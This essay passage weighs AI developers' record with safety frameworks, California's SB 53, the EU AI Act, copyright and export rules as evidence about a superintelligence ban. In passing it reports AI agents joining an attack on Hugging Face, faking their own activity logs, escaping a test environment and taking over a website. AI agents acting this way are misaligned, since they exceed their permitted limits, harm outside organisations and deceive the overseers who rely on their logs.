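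The first alleged breach came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it rated a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without the extra safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The group answered that an earlier, weaker model had already topped tests of that ability, as Fortune (2026) reported. It also thought OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

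OpenAI was responsible for the ambiguity because it had written the rule. Lawyers might have a similar argument over "most domains", but this dispute arose under a law that required the company only to follow its own plan. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law, but when it sued OpenAI nine months later, the suit concerned a different problem.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the summer's attack on Hugging Face and that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. A state official told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's SB 53. KQED explains that the law excludes incidents during safety evaluations, which OpenAI was running, and that most others must be reported only if they kill or injure somebody or cause a catastrophe. At the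 same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack even though the law didn't require it to. The disclosure is less impressive because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and was looking for the culprit. But a day earlier, OpenAI had also disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from its test environment. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents, which the law didn't require them to report either.

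The disclosures were incomplete. Reuters later connected OpenAI to a May incident in which agents took over a German website. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack only for the 18 days from 26 June. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Outside evaluators are much less useful for enforcing a ban if the company can choose the dates and the questions.

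In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal would cover models that could break through another organisation's security and expose confidential information. It apparently wouldn't cover agents that took over OpenAI's own systems, though losing control of those systems could be just as dangerous.

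The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in mid-November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refuses to give details of all the incidents. The state says its subpoenas produced little more than blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

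These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI says it has published technical reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. The complaint's heading cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, although the unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. If the account of the subpoenas is right, a regulator enforcing a ban would need search warrants, because a company can answer a written request very slowly.

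### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, the same threshold as in the Sanders and Casar pause, must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

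The Commission offers a voluntary code of practice as one way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called other parts of the code harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Refusing doesn't breach the Act, because Meta can show compliance in other ways.

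Most of the leading developers signed the code when there was no immediate penalty for staying out, because the Commission couldn't fine anybody under these rules for the first year, but they knew that penalties were coming. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $6 billion, or 6,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

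Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million two years after opening a case against it.

### Pirated books

Copyright law is a much older rule, and the penalties for breaking it can be large. But outsiders can see almost none of a developer's training data, so an author had little chance of learning that a company had copied their book.

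Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books in 2021 and 2022 from collections such as Library Genesis. It could have bought many of them, but its leaders preferred to avoid what Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". Three authors sued in August 2024, based on public information about a well-known training dataset that contained pirated books. The lawsuit forced Anthropic to hand over internal records, which revealed the much larger downloads.

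In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was legal as fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Because American law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, a jury could in theory have awarded about $72 billion.

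Anthropic could have bought printed copies of all those books for about $10 million, plus the cost of scanning, if each had cost $20. The $1.5 billion settlement was far more than that. But buying and scanning would have taken time, and starting early may have earned the company more than it paid in the settlement. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion that month, so the settlement was less than 1 per cent of its value.

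Anthropic began to change its behaviour before anyone sued. It became wary of training on pirated books for legal reasons, and in early 2024 it hired someone to obtain books lawfully. It then spent many millions of dollars buying and scanning printed books, but kept the pirated copies.

Meta also downloaded books from Library Genesis. In 2023, one of its engineers wrote in a message that doing this from a company laptop didn't feel right. The message became public in court records only because authors had sued Meta. Meta won the main part of the case in June 2025, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence that its models hurt the market for their books.

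### Chips in Malaysia and turbines in Memphis

Until the remote access rule of November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent restricted American chips in other countries without breaking American law.

Many Chinese AI companies responded to US chip export controls by training models abroad. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four engineers from one such company had flown to Malaysia with 60 hard drives full of training data in their suitcases, because sending the data over the internet would have taken months. The company had rented about 300 servers there. It first operated through a subsidiary in Singapore, then registered a company in Malaysia when chip sellers began to examine Singaporean customers more closely. Larger developers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, also trained models in South-East Asia.

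This suggests how much trouble a developer will go to for computing power when a rule leaves a legal way to get it. It isn't evidence that these companies would break a law, because they avoided the rule legally.

xAI also relied on a disputed exception to get computing power sooner. For its Colossus supercomputer in Memphis, it brought in as many as 35 gas turbines without air pollution permits, on the argument that temporary turbines didn't need them. In April 2025 an environmental group flew over the site with a thermal camera and found 33 of them giving off heat. The county approved permanent permits for 15 turbines in July. xAI got its electricity months before it had a permit.

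### What obeying cost

In these cases, companies mostly obeyed when doing so took little sacrifice. A few people can write a safety framework in a few months, and it reassures customers without stopping a training run. Developers usually published these frameworks, though sometimes late. They did much worse when obeying would have meant giving up time or computing power, although Claude Opus 4's safeguards are a partial exception.

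Few of these failures were proven to be illegal. The clearest case is Anthropic's library of pirated books, because a judge ruled against the company before it settled. OpenAI disputes the allegations against it, the Chinese developers' rentals were mostly lawful, and no court could fine a company for breaking its promise to the White House.

These cases offer some support for the view that companies would obey a ban. No developer secretly continued an activity after a court or a clearly worded law had forbidden it. No one faced prison either, and the threat of a 20-year sentence might have changed the mind of an engineer who already felt uneasy about downloading books. The companies also disclosed several dangerous incidents that they could legally have hidden.

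The less favourable reading is that developers looked for a way around any rule that threatened to slow down their main product, and often found one. These rules asked for far less than a superintelligence ban would. A company that won't wait for legal copies of books seems unlikely to give up superintelligence because of a law with a debatable definition. This reading fits the burdensome duties better, but it mainly suggests that companies would exploit unclear wording. It is much weaker evidence that they would hide a serious crime.

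None of these rules required a company to give up its central aim. A developer that obeyed all of them could still build the most capable model it could, using books it had bought and turbines with permits. A superintelligence ban would leave no lawful way to reach that goal. Both the gain from breaking the ban and the punishment for it would be far larger than for pirating books. These cases don't show which would matter more to the people in charge.

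The record also omits violations that nobody has discovered. Almost four years passed between Anthropic's first downloads from Library Genesis and the ruling that made them widely known, so violations from 2025 and 2026 may not become public until the end of the decade. Some obedience goes unrecorded too, because journalists don't report that a company quietly turned down a pirated collection. Nearly all the known violations were discovered because a company had published something, an outsider had been harmed, or equipment was visible from the air. Secret research on a better training method might leave none of those traces, so a developer that was already hiding such research well would look as law-abiding as one that did none.
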